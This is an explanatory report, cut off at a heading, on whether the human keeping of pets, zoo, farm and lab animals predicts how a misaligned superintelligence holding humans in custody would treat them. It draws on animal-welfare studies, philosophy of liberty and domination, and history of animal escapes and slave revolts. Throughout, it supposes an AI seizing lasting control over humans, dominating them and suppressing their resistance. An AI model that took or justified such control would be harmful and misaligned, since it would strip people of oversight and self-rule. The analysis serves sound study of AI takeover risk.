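# Where the comparison with kept animals fails for humans in AI custody

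## What does the comparison with kept animals claim?

Humans keep many billions of other animals. They feed and house these animals, decide whether they breed, and usually decide when they die. Since the early decades of AI research, people have used this relationship as a model for how humans would fare beside much more capable machines. Humans might one day be to an AI what dogs, chimpanzees, hens or laboratory mice now are to humans. The keeping analogy is the argument that human treatment of kept animals shows how AI would treat humans, or what life under AI control would be like.

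The AI in these discussions is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Often it is also misaligned, with aims that differ from what its makers or humanity would want. An AI that cared only about chemistry and had no view on people would be misaligned without being hostile. Humans are in custody when an AI has lasting control over their lives and keeps them alive. The keeper controls the conditions of life, and the kept live under them.

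### Minsky's pets and Musk's chimpanzees

The best-known version of the analogy comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and the researchers of the day. Near the end, Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, warns that if humans lost control to computers running a nation's economy or its nuclear defences, they might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He adds, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

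It is uncertain whether Minsky said this. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found many reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, complained that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in it. Decades later, he still said that one of them, a forecast that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, was "made up". That is the only quotation Muehlhauser reports Minsky specifically denying. The rebuttal might show whether Minsky also denied the pets line, but Muehlhauser did not have it and listed whether anyone still had a copy as an open question.

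American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different wording, in which Minsky predicts that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". The remark is therefore best treated as only attributed to Minsky, though its authorship matters little to the argument. In both wordings, being a pet is the good outcome and humans might not get it, but people who repeat the line tend to leave this out.

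Others have compared humans under AI to dogs or chimpanzees. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, published in August 2026, reprinted a line from Shannon, the founder of information theory, about a time when humans will be to robots what dogs are to humans. Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has used chimpanzees. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Musk that humans are trying to understand the universe and are not expanding the chimpanzees' range while they do so. Musk replied that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees and have instead made protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans too. Musk hoped for more, and thought an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, but did not expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Musk thinks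 humans would survive because they are interesting. In Musk's view, wiping them out would free up material for only a trivial number of extra robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

In an older interview, Musk used the same apes as a warning. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats. Some live in zoos, he said, and even the jungles left to the others are rather like big cages. He called this "one possible outcome for us". The two interviews are consistent on the facts, since the protected zones are what chimpanzees have left after humans took most of the rest. Musk was hopeful when he considered whether chimpanzees still exist, and gloomy when he considered how much room they have.

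Animal advocates also use the comparison, but they add a claim about what AI learns from us. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) holds that people fear AI will treat them as they treat animals they have judged less intelligent. It adds that AI is learning from that treatment and could someday apply the same logic to humans. If this is right, animal-keeping is one of the causes of how AI would behave, as well as a model for it. But this claim needs evidence about how training forms an AI system's values, which the resemblance between a caged chimpanzee and a human in custody does not provide.

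### Four ways of keeping an animal

"Kept animals" covers at least four relations. They differ in what the keeper gets, and in what stops the keeper from doing worse.

- Companion animals give their owners company and affection. The owner's fondness is the main limit on harm, with cruelty law behind it, and it protects the animals somebody is fond of for as long as the fondness lasts.
- Zoos and conservation programmes get visitors, knowledge and the survival of a species. An animal on show or in a breeding programme has to stay alive and reasonably healthy, and the public is watching. But the programme often values the population more than the individual, and some zoos kill healthy animals whose genes are already common in it.
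- Farmers get meat, milk, eggs, wool or labour. Cost is the main limit, since a sick or dead animal earns less. Suffering that leaves output untouched escapes that limit, welfare law catches only some of it, and the protection goes when the use goes, as working horses found after the tractor.
- Laboratories get data. Review committees ask researchers to use fewer animals and hurt them less, and an animal in poor condition can spoil a result. Where the experiment is a study of injury or disease, though, these rules can only reduce the harm, because the harm is part of the design.

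Much of the disagreement between hopeful and gloomy users of the analogy comes from picking different groups on this list. Minsky's line is about pets, while Musk's comparison with chimpanzees fits zoos and reserves. Someone choosing by headcount would pick farmed animals, which far outnumber the other groups combined.

Headcount is a poor guide to how an AI would keep humans, however. Hens live as they do because people want eggs, and there is no obvious product that a superintelligence would want from human bodies. A better guide is which keeper's motive an AI might share. Musk's answer is curiosity. Curiosity would be a reason to keep humans alive, but people keep animals in laboratories as well as zoos out of curiosity, so even if he is right, we could infer little about how the humans would live.

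### When a difference defeats the argument

The comparison with kept animals is an argument from analogy. Two cases share some features, the first has a further feature, and so the second probably has it too. In both cases here, one side controls the other, and there is a large capability gap between them, meaning a difference in intelligence, speed, knowledge and power. Owners mostly feed and shelter their dogs, so by this argument an AI would mostly feed and shelter its humans.

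The number of features the cases share matters much less than whether those features explain the one being inferred. People are far cleverer than both dogs and rats, yet they poison rats. Cleverness and control therefore cannot be why people feed dogs. They feed dogs mainly because they are fond of them, so the argument works only if an AI would be fond of humans or have some other motive with the same effect.

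A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that bears on the conclusion drawn from the analogy. Most differences are irrelevant to that conclusion. For example, an AI runs on chips and a dog owner on neurons, but this matters only if someone can connect it to how the keeper behaves.

A difference between humans and kept animals can make the human case look worse, better, or just harder to predict. People tend to confuse "worse" with "harder to predict". If an AI keeper had no fondness for humans, well-fed dogs would no longer be evidence that it would feed them, but this wouldn't show that it would starve them. Showing that humans would do worse than dogs takes a further reason, such as the AI having another use for the farmland. Some differences may help humans. Unlike hens, they can tell a keeper in words what is wrong with their conditions, though this only helps if the keeper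 has some reason to respond.

### Conduct and condition

The comparison with kept animals supports two inferences, which people who use it often fail to distinguish. The first is about whether an AI would keep humans and how well it would treat them. The second is about what life would be like for the humans it kept.

Kept animals are a bad sample for judging whether an AI would keep humans at all, because they include only species that humans did keep. An estimate of how often a stronger party spares a weaker one has to cover all the species humans have dealt with, including those they ignored and those they wiped out, such as the great auk and Steller's sea cow.

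Brennan-Marquez attempts something like this in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The essay, an entry in a contest on AI worldviews first published on the Effective Altruism Forum, is partly a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. Brennan-Marquez accepts that the fable may fit but says many other animal stories might fit equally well, and asks which outcomes are common.

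The first step of the argument is that powerful agents with conflicting aims mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, none of which is catastrophic. In mutualism, both sides benefit. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators off and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers practise avoidance when they keep away from jellyfish without trying to exterminate them. Humans are indifferent to plankton and to most other species. The second step is that greater capability does not make catastrophe more likely. It makes eliminating a threat easier, but it also makes avoiding the threat or cooperating with it easier, and the choice depends on which is easiest. Brennan-Marquez concludes that AGI is highly unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans, and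 suspects that much of the fear comes from one especially horrible possibility, an AI that enjoys human suffering.

Both steps are weaker than they look. The claim that peaceful outcomes are the norm relies heavily on sea creatures. Brennan-Marquez notes that the ocean species humans avoid or ignore vastly outnumber the mammals humans have dealt with. But humans have left most of those ocean species alone because they wanted little from them and could seldom reach them. An AI could easily want the farmland humans occupy and the energy and metals they use. That puts humans in a position closer to that of large animals living on land that settlers had plans for, which have fared much worse than sea creatures. Brennan-Marquez concedes part of this, granting that human indifference has been bad for many rainforest species and that an AI bent on turning the earth into a perfect sphere would be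 bad for people.

If greater capability makes every option easier for the keeper, the order of the options from easiest to hardest could change in any direction, which is a reason to call the odds unknown rather than unchanged. Mutualism also depends on the weaker party offering something that is hard to replace, and a more capable keeper can replace more things.

The remaining argument is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that a stronger party always exterminates a weaker one. It is less relevant to custody, since nobody keeps jellyfish or plankton. Brennan-Marquez comes closest to discussing custody in a passage on domestication, which suggests that an AI might to some extent "farm" humans in case they prove useful later. Brennan-Marquez thinks this need not be a catastrophe, because Bengal cats no longer have to spend their energy looking for food, which seems a major improvement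 for them.

At that point the argument has moved from how keepers behave to whether those they keep live well. The fact that people feed their cats is evidence about keepers, but it does not show that humans would do well living like well-fed cats, because that depends on what humans need. Brennan-Marquez partly recognizes this difficulty and asks in a parenthesis whether bengal cats experience ennui. Some philosophers raise a different objection, that the pet of a kind owner is still unfree.

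The two inferences should be kept apart because a difference between the cases can undermine one without affecting the other. For example, a polar bear in a zoo might walk the same few metres back and forth all day. If an AI keeper would feel none of the affection that zoo staff feel for their bears, we lose one reason to expect it to behave as the staff do, which weakens the inference about conduct. The inference about condition is unaffected. The enclosure makes the bear pace, however the staff feel about it, and if confinement did something similar to humans, it would do so whether or not their keeper was affectionate.

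The rest of this report assumes that an AI has control and that some humans are alive under it. Whether an AI will ever take control, and whether it would then kill everyone, are separate disputes. The assumption leaves open how many people live, for how long and in what state, and what the AI wants them for.

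## Is captivity itself worse for humans than for animals?

A zoo can harm a bear through poor conditions, such as a small, dull enclosure, or through captivity itself, which no better enclosure would fix. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, call these the conditions of captivity and the fact of captivity. A superintelligence could presumably provide very good conditions, so for humans a lot depends on whether captivity itself is harmful. If it harms humans but not most animals, a contented dog is poor evidence that a human living in equal comfort would be doing well.

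In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity*, the philosopher Lori Gruen counts normally functioning adults as captives when others confine and control them and they depend on their controllers for their basic needs. AI custody could be looser than this. An AI might let people live and travel where they liked while it kept control of the power grid, the farms and the weapons. Most of the evidence on captive animals comes from cages and enclosures, so it applies mainly to the strictest forms of custody.

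### What captive animals do

Researchers call a captive polar bear's pacing stereotypic behaviour, which is repetitive, abnormal for the species and usually a sign of poor welfare. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) compiled published observations of 456 captive carnivores, from 27 species, that pace or otherwise repeatedly trace the same route. Polar bears with this habit showed it in a median of 52% of observations. The paper also used records of 13,518 zoo births. Fewer than half of zoo-born polar bear cubs reach the age of one, and they seem to die at a slightly higher rate than wild cubs, although zoos protect them from hunger and predators. Red fox cubs do much better in zoos, where under 26% die in their first year, compared with 39% to 76% in the wild.

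To find out why species differ so much, Bandeli and colleagues examined a dozen traits that might go with having a large home range. The best predictor of problems in captivity was an itinerant way of life, which they measured by dividing the distance an animal travels in a day by the distance around its yearly range. Species with a low figure, which use one part of a large range for a while and then move on, pace the most. Even without polar bears, an extreme case, the measure accounted for 44% of the variation in pacing between species. It also predicted early deaths, though less well. Daily travel distance alone did not predict pacing.

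Bandeli and colleagues suspect that itinerant animals may miss deciding when to leave, which way to go and where to settle, though they think a lack of novelty or mental challenge could also explain the pattern. If the loss of these decisions explains it, strict captivity could be hard on humans, who make such decisions all their lives. But a comparison of about twenty carnivore species can't separate these explanations, and humans differ from polar bears in many other ways.

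Chimpanzees are a closer comparison. *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?* (Birkett and Newton-Fisher, 2011) covers 40 chimpanzees living in social groups at six accredited zoos in the United States and Britain. Birkett watched each animal for 30 hours, looking for 37 abnormal behaviours such as rocking, plucking out hair and eating faeces. Every chimpanzee showed at least two of them. The median animal spent 4.4% of its time this way, and the most extreme spent over 60%. Newton-Fisher watched wild chimpanzees in Uganda for 1,023 hours and saw none of the 37. Sex, age, upbringing and previous housing did not explain the differences between the zoo animals, and the zoos already provided company and stimulation. Birkett and Newton-Fisher therefore suggest that captivity itself may be a cause.

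Other studies have found less abnormal behaviour. For *Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees* (2016), Jacobson, Ross and Bloomsmith surveyed staff at 26 accredited American zoos, who reported abnormal behaviour in 64% of the chimpanzees. This figure may be compatible with Birkett and Newton-Fisher's, since busy staff could easily miss brief acts that a full-time observer would record. Eating faeces, the most common behaviour on Birkett and Newton-Fisher's list, also occurs in at least six wild populations, so it is not a clear sign of distress.

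*The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation* covers ten former pet and performing chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Spain. They spent only 1.73% of their time on abnormal behaviour, and three of them accounted for about four fifths of it. Those three had all lived in isolation before the sanctuary took them in as adults. The whole group was still captive, so if captivity itself were the main cause, the behaviour would probably be spread more evenly.

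In a zoo, the effects of captivity itself are hard to separate from those of the living conditions. Zoo chimpanzees have less room than wild ones, cannot choose their company and eat what their keepers give them. These are living conditions, even if no zoo knows how to improve them much further. The observations are good evidence that existing zoos, including good ones, do not fully suit chimpanzees. They do not show whether a chimpanzee would still be badly off in a place that supplied everything it wanted.

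*Nature calls* (Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of pet owners about 1,378 parrots of 50 species. In species with large brains for their body size, more of the birds bit the bars of the cage, traced routes or twirled their heads. Feather-plucking had no clear link with brain size, and was more common in species whose wild food takes a lot of handling. Mellor and colleagues call the brain-size result the first empirical evidence that intelligence can make welfare in captivity worse. If the trend held well beyond parrots, humans would be among the species most at risk. That is far from certain, because humans in custody could talk, read and invent things to do, while a parrot in a cage with a dish of processed feed has few such options. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more intelligent captives adapt better.

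### Do the animals know they are captive?

None of these behaviours requires an animal to know that someone is holding it captive. Pacing may begin as an attempt to escape, as Bandeli and colleagues note, but a bear can want to get past a wall without knowing who built it or how long it will stand.

A rough test of whether remembering freedom makes captivity worse is to see if wild-born chimpanzees show more abnormal behaviour than captive-born ones. Birkett and Newton-Fisher found no difference between the nine wild-born animals in their sample and the captive-born ones, whether they counted kinds of behaviour, bouts or minutes. *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation* also reports no difference, though its wild-born animals had a higher average. I would not put much weight on these results in either direction, because the groups are tiny, many of the wild-born animals had probably had decades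 to adjust, and a chimpanzee might remember the forest without behaving abnormally as a result.

Bandeli and colleagues end by asking, as other zoo researchers have before them, whether an animal born in a zoo perceives its enclosure as a small home range or as a limit on its own choices, a question nobody has answered.

However, animals do react badly to having no control, and they don't need to understand captivity to do so. *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (Schmidt, 2015) cites a 1967 experiment in which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks. Dogs in one group could end the shocks for both groups by pressing a panel, and they recovered quickly. The other dogs later behaved helplessly, even in very different situations. Since the shocks were the same, the difference must have come from control. This is probably the closest the animal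 evidence comes to showing harm from captivity itself, but the dogs lacked control over something painful. It is much less clear that dogs mind lacking control over something pleasant, such as when they get a good meal.

Browning and Veit warn against treating every caged animal as if it were a human prisoner. Prisons are partly meant to be unpleasant, unlike good zoos. Wild animals are also less free than they look, since neighbours, predators and the need for water keep most of them within fixed ranges, where they follow the same tracks at much the same times each day. Browning and Veit conclude that only measuring welfare in captive and wild animals can settle how much freedom matters to them.

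### What knowledge adds for humans

Humans in custody could know who their keeper was, that their custody had no end date, and that their children would live under it too. The animal evidence contains nothing comparable, and the nearest human case is prison. A prisoner with a release date can count down the days, which is impossible for someone held in an identical cell until the authorities decide otherwise.

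Between 2005 and 2012, courts in England and Wales gave thousands of people sentences with no fixed release date, called Imprisonment for Public Protection. After a minimum term, these prisoners had to persuade the Parole Board that it was safe to release them. Even if they were more distressed than other prisoners, we would not know how much the lack of a release date contributed, because courts chose them for being dangerous and many may have had more problems from the start. But it is hard to believe that it makes no difference, and AI custody, which is lasting by definition, would not have a release date either.

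Understanding a restriction can also make it easier to bear. A person who goes into hospital for an operation knows what the pain is for and roughly when it will stop, while a cat at the vet knows neither. Schmidt points out that animals may therefore find some restrictions more stressful than humans would, and quotes the theologian Andrew Linzey on captured wild primates, who experience "the raw terror of not knowing". An AI could explain its reasons to humans, which a zoo cannot do for a gorilla. If it closed a region because of an epidemic, people might resent the closure and still accept it.

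How much it helps people to know why they are in custody depends on the reason. A hen does not know when it will be slaughtered, and knowing would not make it happier. If the AI kept people because it wanted experimental subjects, they would feel better from day to day if they didn't know. Humans would also have trouble checking what a far more capable keeper told them, so even a good and true explanation might not reassure them. Knowledge therefore makes the effects of captivity harder to predict for humans than for animals, because it can make captivity either better or worse. It clearly makes captivity worse when custody is permanent and people cannot accept the reason for it.

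### Cochrane's argument from autonomy

Many people think captivity can harm someone who never finds out about it, in which case knowledge is only part of the difference. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, makes a detailed case that captivity as such is bad for humans and not for most animals. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Something is in an individual's interest if it makes life go better for that individual. Being a finer specimen of one's species does not count.
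2. Liberty makes human lives go better in itself, quite apart from the pleasure it brings or the desires it helps people satisfy. Humans therefore have an intrinsic interest in liberty.
3. They have it because most adult humans are autonomous, meaning that they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.
4. Most animals cannot do this.
5. Most animals therefore have only an instrumental interest in liberty. Captivity harms them when it makes them suffer or costs them some other good, and otherwise it does not.

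Cochrane supports the second step with two cases. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with good friends and a loving wife, but he does not know that they are actors and that his life is a television programme. If liberty mattered only for the pleasure it brings, Truman would lack nothing important. Most of us think he does lack something important, and that he should learn the truth even if it makes him less happy.

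The other case, about desires, is a woman who grows up as a slave. Her upbringing leads her to believe that her life is worth less than her master's and to want above all to serve him, and she gets what she wants every day. Freeing her would go against her wishes, yet Cochrane expects most of us to think it would be good for her. A defender of the simpler theories could count only the pleasures of self-governing people, or only desires that people formed freely. Cochrane replies that this concedes the point, because it makes liberty part of what makes the pleasure or the satisfied desire valuable.

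Everyone Truman loves is lying to him, and that may bother us more than his lack of liberty. An AI could hold humans without lying to them, so the slave case, which involves no such deception, is the better guide. But the slave's wish to serve is an adaptive preference, one she formed by adjusting to the few options she had, and we may be objecting to how she came by it. (Whether a keeper could make humans content by altering them is a separate problem.) Both cases also rely on the reader's intuitions. Browning and Veit judge animal welfare purely by how life feels to the animal, and anyone who applied the same standard to humans would say that Truman is fine until he discovers the deception.

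For the fourth step, Cochrane distinguishes having desires from reflecting on them. Rats, frogs and cats pursue what they want, but little in their behaviour or physiology indicates that they can consider whether it is worth wanting. Great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions. Anecdotes describe gorillas expressing regret, which would require some reflection on the past, but some experiments indicate that even great apes have trouble restraining their immediate desires. Cochrane does not know whether these animals are autonomous, and recommends that the law give them the benefit of the doubt and prohibit people from keeping them.

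The contrast is clearest in Cochrane's comparison of a show-jumping horse with a gymnast. People routinely breed, raise and train horses just for show jumping. Doing the same to a child for gymnastics would plainly be wrong, even with kind trainers, because the child could have chosen another life. The horse had no plan for its life that training could displace. Trainers who beat the horse or stabled it badly would harm it by making it suffer, not by taking away its liberty.

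If Cochrane is right, this difference makes the human case worse. However good the food and housing, an AI could not keep a human perfectly well, as it could a horse. How much worse captivity is for humans depends on how much of their lives the AI decides. An AI that assigned everyone an occupation would treat them all like the gymnast. If it only stopped people from building rival AIs, they could still live nearly every kind of life they now choose. Consent also matters, since Cochrane allows that autonomous people may choose to give others authority over parts of their lives. A generation that knowingly put an AI in charge might not be wronged in the way a conquered one would be, though its grandchildren would have had no say.

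### Are animals harmed by captivity as such?

Cochrane accepts that, on this argument, humans who lack autonomy, such as infants and people with severe mental disabilities, also have no intrinsic interest in liberty. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, thinks the argument goes wrong here. Wilcox imagines a horse called Florence, who lives on a nature reserve with a devoted ranger. The ranger has planned every minute of Florence's day so that she gets everything that is good for her to want, at the best time, and she never chooses anything. Wilcox thinks something is missing from her life, because the schedule stops her from forming desires she would have developed if left to herself, such as to swim in a particular lake or spend time with a particular horse. If liberty mattered to Florence only as a way of satisfying desires, nothing would be missing,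 and the ranger might even have a duty to run her life this way.

People who feel nothing for Florence may react differently to James, a severely autistic man in residential care who loves the game Jenga. Sometimes James prefers to sit alone, although he gets less out of it. His upbringing left him with a strong wish to do as he is told, so his support worker gets him to play by telling him he must. Wilcox thinks the support worker wrongs James, even though he ends up more satisfied. Similarly, under Britain's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people who cannot make major decisions keep the right to make smaller ones, including unwise ones, unless they would come to serious harm.

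Wilcox then compares two people who have no plan for their lives and spend most days watching television or seeing friends. One could form a life plan but never thinks of it, while the other can't because of an intellectual disability. It would be odd to say that only the first determines the course of her own life, when both make the same sort of choices equally unreflectively. Wilcox concludes that self-determination takes only agency, the ability to make choices. An autonomous person is both the architect and the builder of a life, and someone without autonomy can still be a builder who works without a plan. Animals choose when to eat, where to sleep and whom to avoid, so they are builders too, and captivity harms them even when they feel no worse for it.

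If Wilcox is right, the difference between humans and animals is one of degree. The argument raises the estimate of how much captivity harms a horse without lowering the estimate for humans. It also makes the keeping analogy more informative, since Florence's loss becomes a smaller version of what a human would lose. The weak point is the step from James to Florence. Our unease about James may come from habits of respect for people in general, and few dog owners feel they have wronged a dog by choosing the route of its walk. Wilcox replies that consistency requires treating the two cases alike unless someone can name a relevant difference. That is fair, but a defender of Cochrane would say that autonomy is that difference and give up the intuition about James.

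Wilcox holds that how much liberty someone has should depend on how well they can understand the results of their choices, which is why carers may stop a person without autonomy from doing themselves serious harm. A superintelligence could use the same reasoning to restrict nearly every human choice. Wilcox would let fully autonomous people take even grave risks with their own lives. This protects humans if autonomy is a fixed threshold that they have already passed, but not if they are judged by how well they understand things compared with their keeper.

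Gruen rejects Cochrane's definition of autonomy. If autonomy means ruling oneself, many animals have some, because they store food for later, make and break alliances, and adapt what they learn from others. Gruen also thinks captivity can violate an animal's dignity without causing obvious suffering, and gives the example of a circus bear in a frilly apron pushing a toy pram around the ring. This may wrong the bear, but the bear presumably doesn't know it looks ridiculous. A human would know, so even if both have dignity, humiliation is a further harm that falls mostly on humans.

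Critics can also challenge Cochrane by defining liberty only as the absence of interference, or of anyone's power to interfere at will. On that definition, perhaps any being that can act has an interest in liberty, which a right to be free should protect. This objection needs an account of why interference is bad for an animal that gets everything it wants anyway. Wilcox offers one. Without such an account, Cochrane can still reply that a well-treated pet dog can pursue food, comfort, exercise and company under its owner's control, while a well-treated slave cannot pursue a life of her own.

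Schmidt leaves open whether animals have an intrinsic interest in freedom and argues that the question matters less than Cochrane supposes. Even a purely instrumental good can be impossible to replace if nobody knows in advance what it will be needed for. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Carter, in which one person can choose among ten careers and another can only teach or do nothing. Both currently want to teach, but the first person is better placed because people change and are often wrong about what will suit them. The case for leaving options open also applies to animals, and is in one way stronger for them, because keepers can't ask a pig what it wants. A keeper who tries to supply the benefits of freedom without the freedom itself will probably supply the wrong ones.

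On this view, humans and animals differ less in practice, since both need room to choose, whatever their deeper interests are. The argument also depends on the keeper not knowing what its captives want, so it is less secure for humans under AI than for pigs under farmers. Humans can say what they want, and a superintelligence might predict what they will want next year better than they can. The better it gets at this, the weaker Schmidt's argument from ignorance becomes, though people would still benefit from feeling in control. If an AI could give everyone exactly what they would have chosen, the main remaining reason to let them choose would be the intrinsic argument, either Cochrane's or Wilcox's.

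### The pet of a kind owner

The republican tradition in political philosophy offers an older reason for thinking that good treatment is not enough. In this tradition, being free means not being subject to domination. Philip Pettit, its leading modern defender, says that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of those affected, as they see them. Cochrane gives the example of a benevolent slave-owner who never interferes with a slave. Republicans call the slave unfree because he can do as he likes only as long as the owner allows it.

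Pettit also offers an informal check for domination, the "eyeball test". People pass it if they can look each other in the eye without needing to flatter the other person or fear their bad moods. An employee who laughs at the boss's jokes to keep a job fails the test. Humans who praised an AI's decisions because it controlled their food supply would fail it too.

Minsky supposedly said that we might be lucky enough to become pets, but everything would then depend on our keeper's goodwill. A dog has a better life with a kind owner than with a cruel one, but the kind owner still has the power to have it put down, even if kindness makes them less likely to use it. The same would be true of a friendly AI. On Pettit's account, citizens can live under a powerful government without being dominated because they can contest its decisions and ultimately remove it. Humans could not remove a superintelligence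 that could defeat every attempt, so it would dominate them even if it always listened to them politely.

One objection is that an AI would not dominate humans if its design made it unable to want to harm anyone. Human safety would then no longer depend on the AI's choices. The AI would be more like gravity, which can kill people but does not dominate them. An AI that merely happens not to want to harm anyone would still dominate humans, since nothing would stop it if its wishes changed. The objection seems correct to me about deliberate harm.

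Making an AI unable to want to harm people would leave two problems. First, people would have to know about the limit. If they could not verify it, they would have the same reasons as before to flatter the AI and keep quiet, and would still fail the eyeball test. Second, someone would have to define "harm". The AI might still stop people from smoking, climbing mountains or having a fourth child, all for their own good. People who disagreed could not appeal, and making the AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers had made about what is good for people. To avoid domination altogether, the AI would have to be unable to override what people want after thinking it over, including a wish to take back control. Such an AI would hardly be a keeper, so the objection succeeds fully only against an AI that does not have humans in custody.

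Domination is another reason to think that custody is worse for humans than for pets, though pets are dominated just as thoroughly. Schmidt doubts that animals have any reason to care about power that nobody uses. A dog reacts to what its owner does, and perhaps to signs of what the owner is about to do. Humans would always know about the AI's power, and might plan their careers, friendships and what they say in public around it.

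It is hard to say how much this would spoil a life. People already live under some powers they cannot contest. A few governments could kill most of the people in a distant country with nuclear weapons, and those people have no vote in the matter. This is a wrong, or at least a danger, but most of them still live good lives, mainly by not thinking about it. People under a kind AI might do the same, although its power would affect many more of their daily choices than nuclear weapons do.

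## Would the human ability to organise resistance change how humans were kept?

People can fight a power they resent, and a keeper that expected this might treat them differently from a dog. It could guard them more closely, give them some of what they wanted, or decide that they were too dangerous to keep. The comparison with kept animals fails here only if animals resist much less than humans do, and some animals have resisted more than their keepers expected.

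### Animals that plan and escape

In 1997 keepers at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden noticed that a chimpanzee named Santino was throwing far more stones than usual at visitors. While cleaning his island, they found five piles of stones along the shore facing the public. A keeper then hid and watched him take stones from the moat in the morning and pile them up. The next year he started breaking off pieces of concrete to add to the piles. Osvath (2009) described about a decade of this behaviour in *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* and took it as evidence of foresight, because Santino was calm while he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them hours later.

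But nobody had recorded how Santino made the first piles. According to ENN, an environmental news service, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth and others suggested that he might have collected the stones for some other reason and only later thought of throwing them. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, responded with closer observations from 2010. At the start of that season, Santino displayed aggressively before throwing, which gave a guide time to move the visitors out of range. After three failures he changed his approach. He walked towards the group with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to pick an apple out of the water and bite it, and threw once he was close enough. The next day, when the visitors had gone, he brought hay from his indoor quarters and used it to hide concrete near where they would stand. He does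 seem to have anticipated what visitors would do, though he need not have understood what they believed.

Fu Manchu, an orangutan at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, repeatedly got out of his enclosure in the late 1960s, along with four other orangutans. In Radiolab's *Fu Manchu* (2010), the former head keeper, Jerry Stones, recalls blaming the staff for leaving a furnace-room door unlocked and threatening to fire someone. Then the keepers saw Fu Manchu working at the lock. They began clearing the enclosure of sticks every day, but he got out again. Stones eventually spotted a shiny wire in Fu Manchu's mouth, about four inches long and bent to fit inside his lower lip. He had been using it to pull back the latch. The primatologist Rob Shumaker told Radiolab that the story could not prove deception, though he had no doubt about it himself. Stones was telling the story some forty years later, so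 a few details may be embellished.

The historian Jason Hribal has collected many such cases and regards them as resistance. His *Orangutans, Resistance and the Zoo* (2008) describes Ken Allen, an orangutan who kept climbing out of an enclosure at San Diego Zoo in the 1980s. The zoo raised and smoothed the walls, added electric wires, brought in females to distract him and disguised keepers as tourists to spy on him. The Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist* reported the disguise at the time. Another orangutan there, Kumang, got out with her sister's help, using a mop handle that one had to hold in place while the other climbed. The zoo eventually put all its orangutans in basement cells for three months and rebuilt the enclosure, on a budget of $45,000.

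Critics mostly accept that these events happened but dispute the animals' motives. Russell, in *Ventriloquists for the powerless*, a review of Hribal's book *Fear of the Animal Planet*, finds the descriptions of behaviour well supported, usually by several eyewitnesses. But Russell thinks nobody can substantiate the political awareness that Hribal attributes to the animals, such as a "dream of freedom". Even sympathetic researchers have trouble classifying the cases. Whitehall (2022), in *‘When They Fight Back’*, tried to sort reports of animals fighting humans into reaction, revolt and resistance, but found that the categories did not work.

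Russell's objection seems right, but it matters less to a keeper than to a historian, because a zoo has to replace a lock that an orangutan can open, whatever the orangutan was thinking.

### What humans add

Animals also resist, but human resistance can spread much further and last much longer. Kumang and her sister cooperated to get over one wall. Fu Manchu invented his trick alone, and nothing in Stones's account suggests that another orangutan learned it. People can agree on a plan with others they have never met, keep it secret for months and choose a date. They can also tell their children why the last attempt failed, so a keeper that defeats one revolt may face a better one thirty years later.

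Humans who revolt also usually state their demands, so their keeper could respond by meeting some of them, which zoos can rarely do. The San Diego keepers could only guess what Ken Allen, an orangutan, wanted, and they guessed that he wanted female company.

But humans find it hard to organise too, even when they have strong reasons to. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarises research by the economic historian David Richardson, who used records of more than 27,000 Atlantic slave voyages and counted 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860. That is about 1.5% of the voyages, but the records have gaps, and Richardson thinks as many as 10% of ships in the eighteenth century may have had a revolt.

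*Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, by Andrew Marcum and David Skarbek, explains the low rate of revolt partly as a collective action problem. A successful revolt would free every captive, including those who took no part, but if it failed, the crew would torture and kill the conspirators. Each captive therefore had a reason to let others take the risk. According to PsyPost, Marcum and Skarbek examined 5,946 voyages from 1750 to 1775 and found that revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives, where people could more easily see who was joining in. A revolt that interrupted loading might also leave a ship with fewer captives, which would produce the same pattern. Marcum and Skarbek also argue that a common language and culture made revolt easier. Richardson's *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2017) puts more weight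 on political and economic differences between the African regions that the captives came from.

### How human keepers have responded

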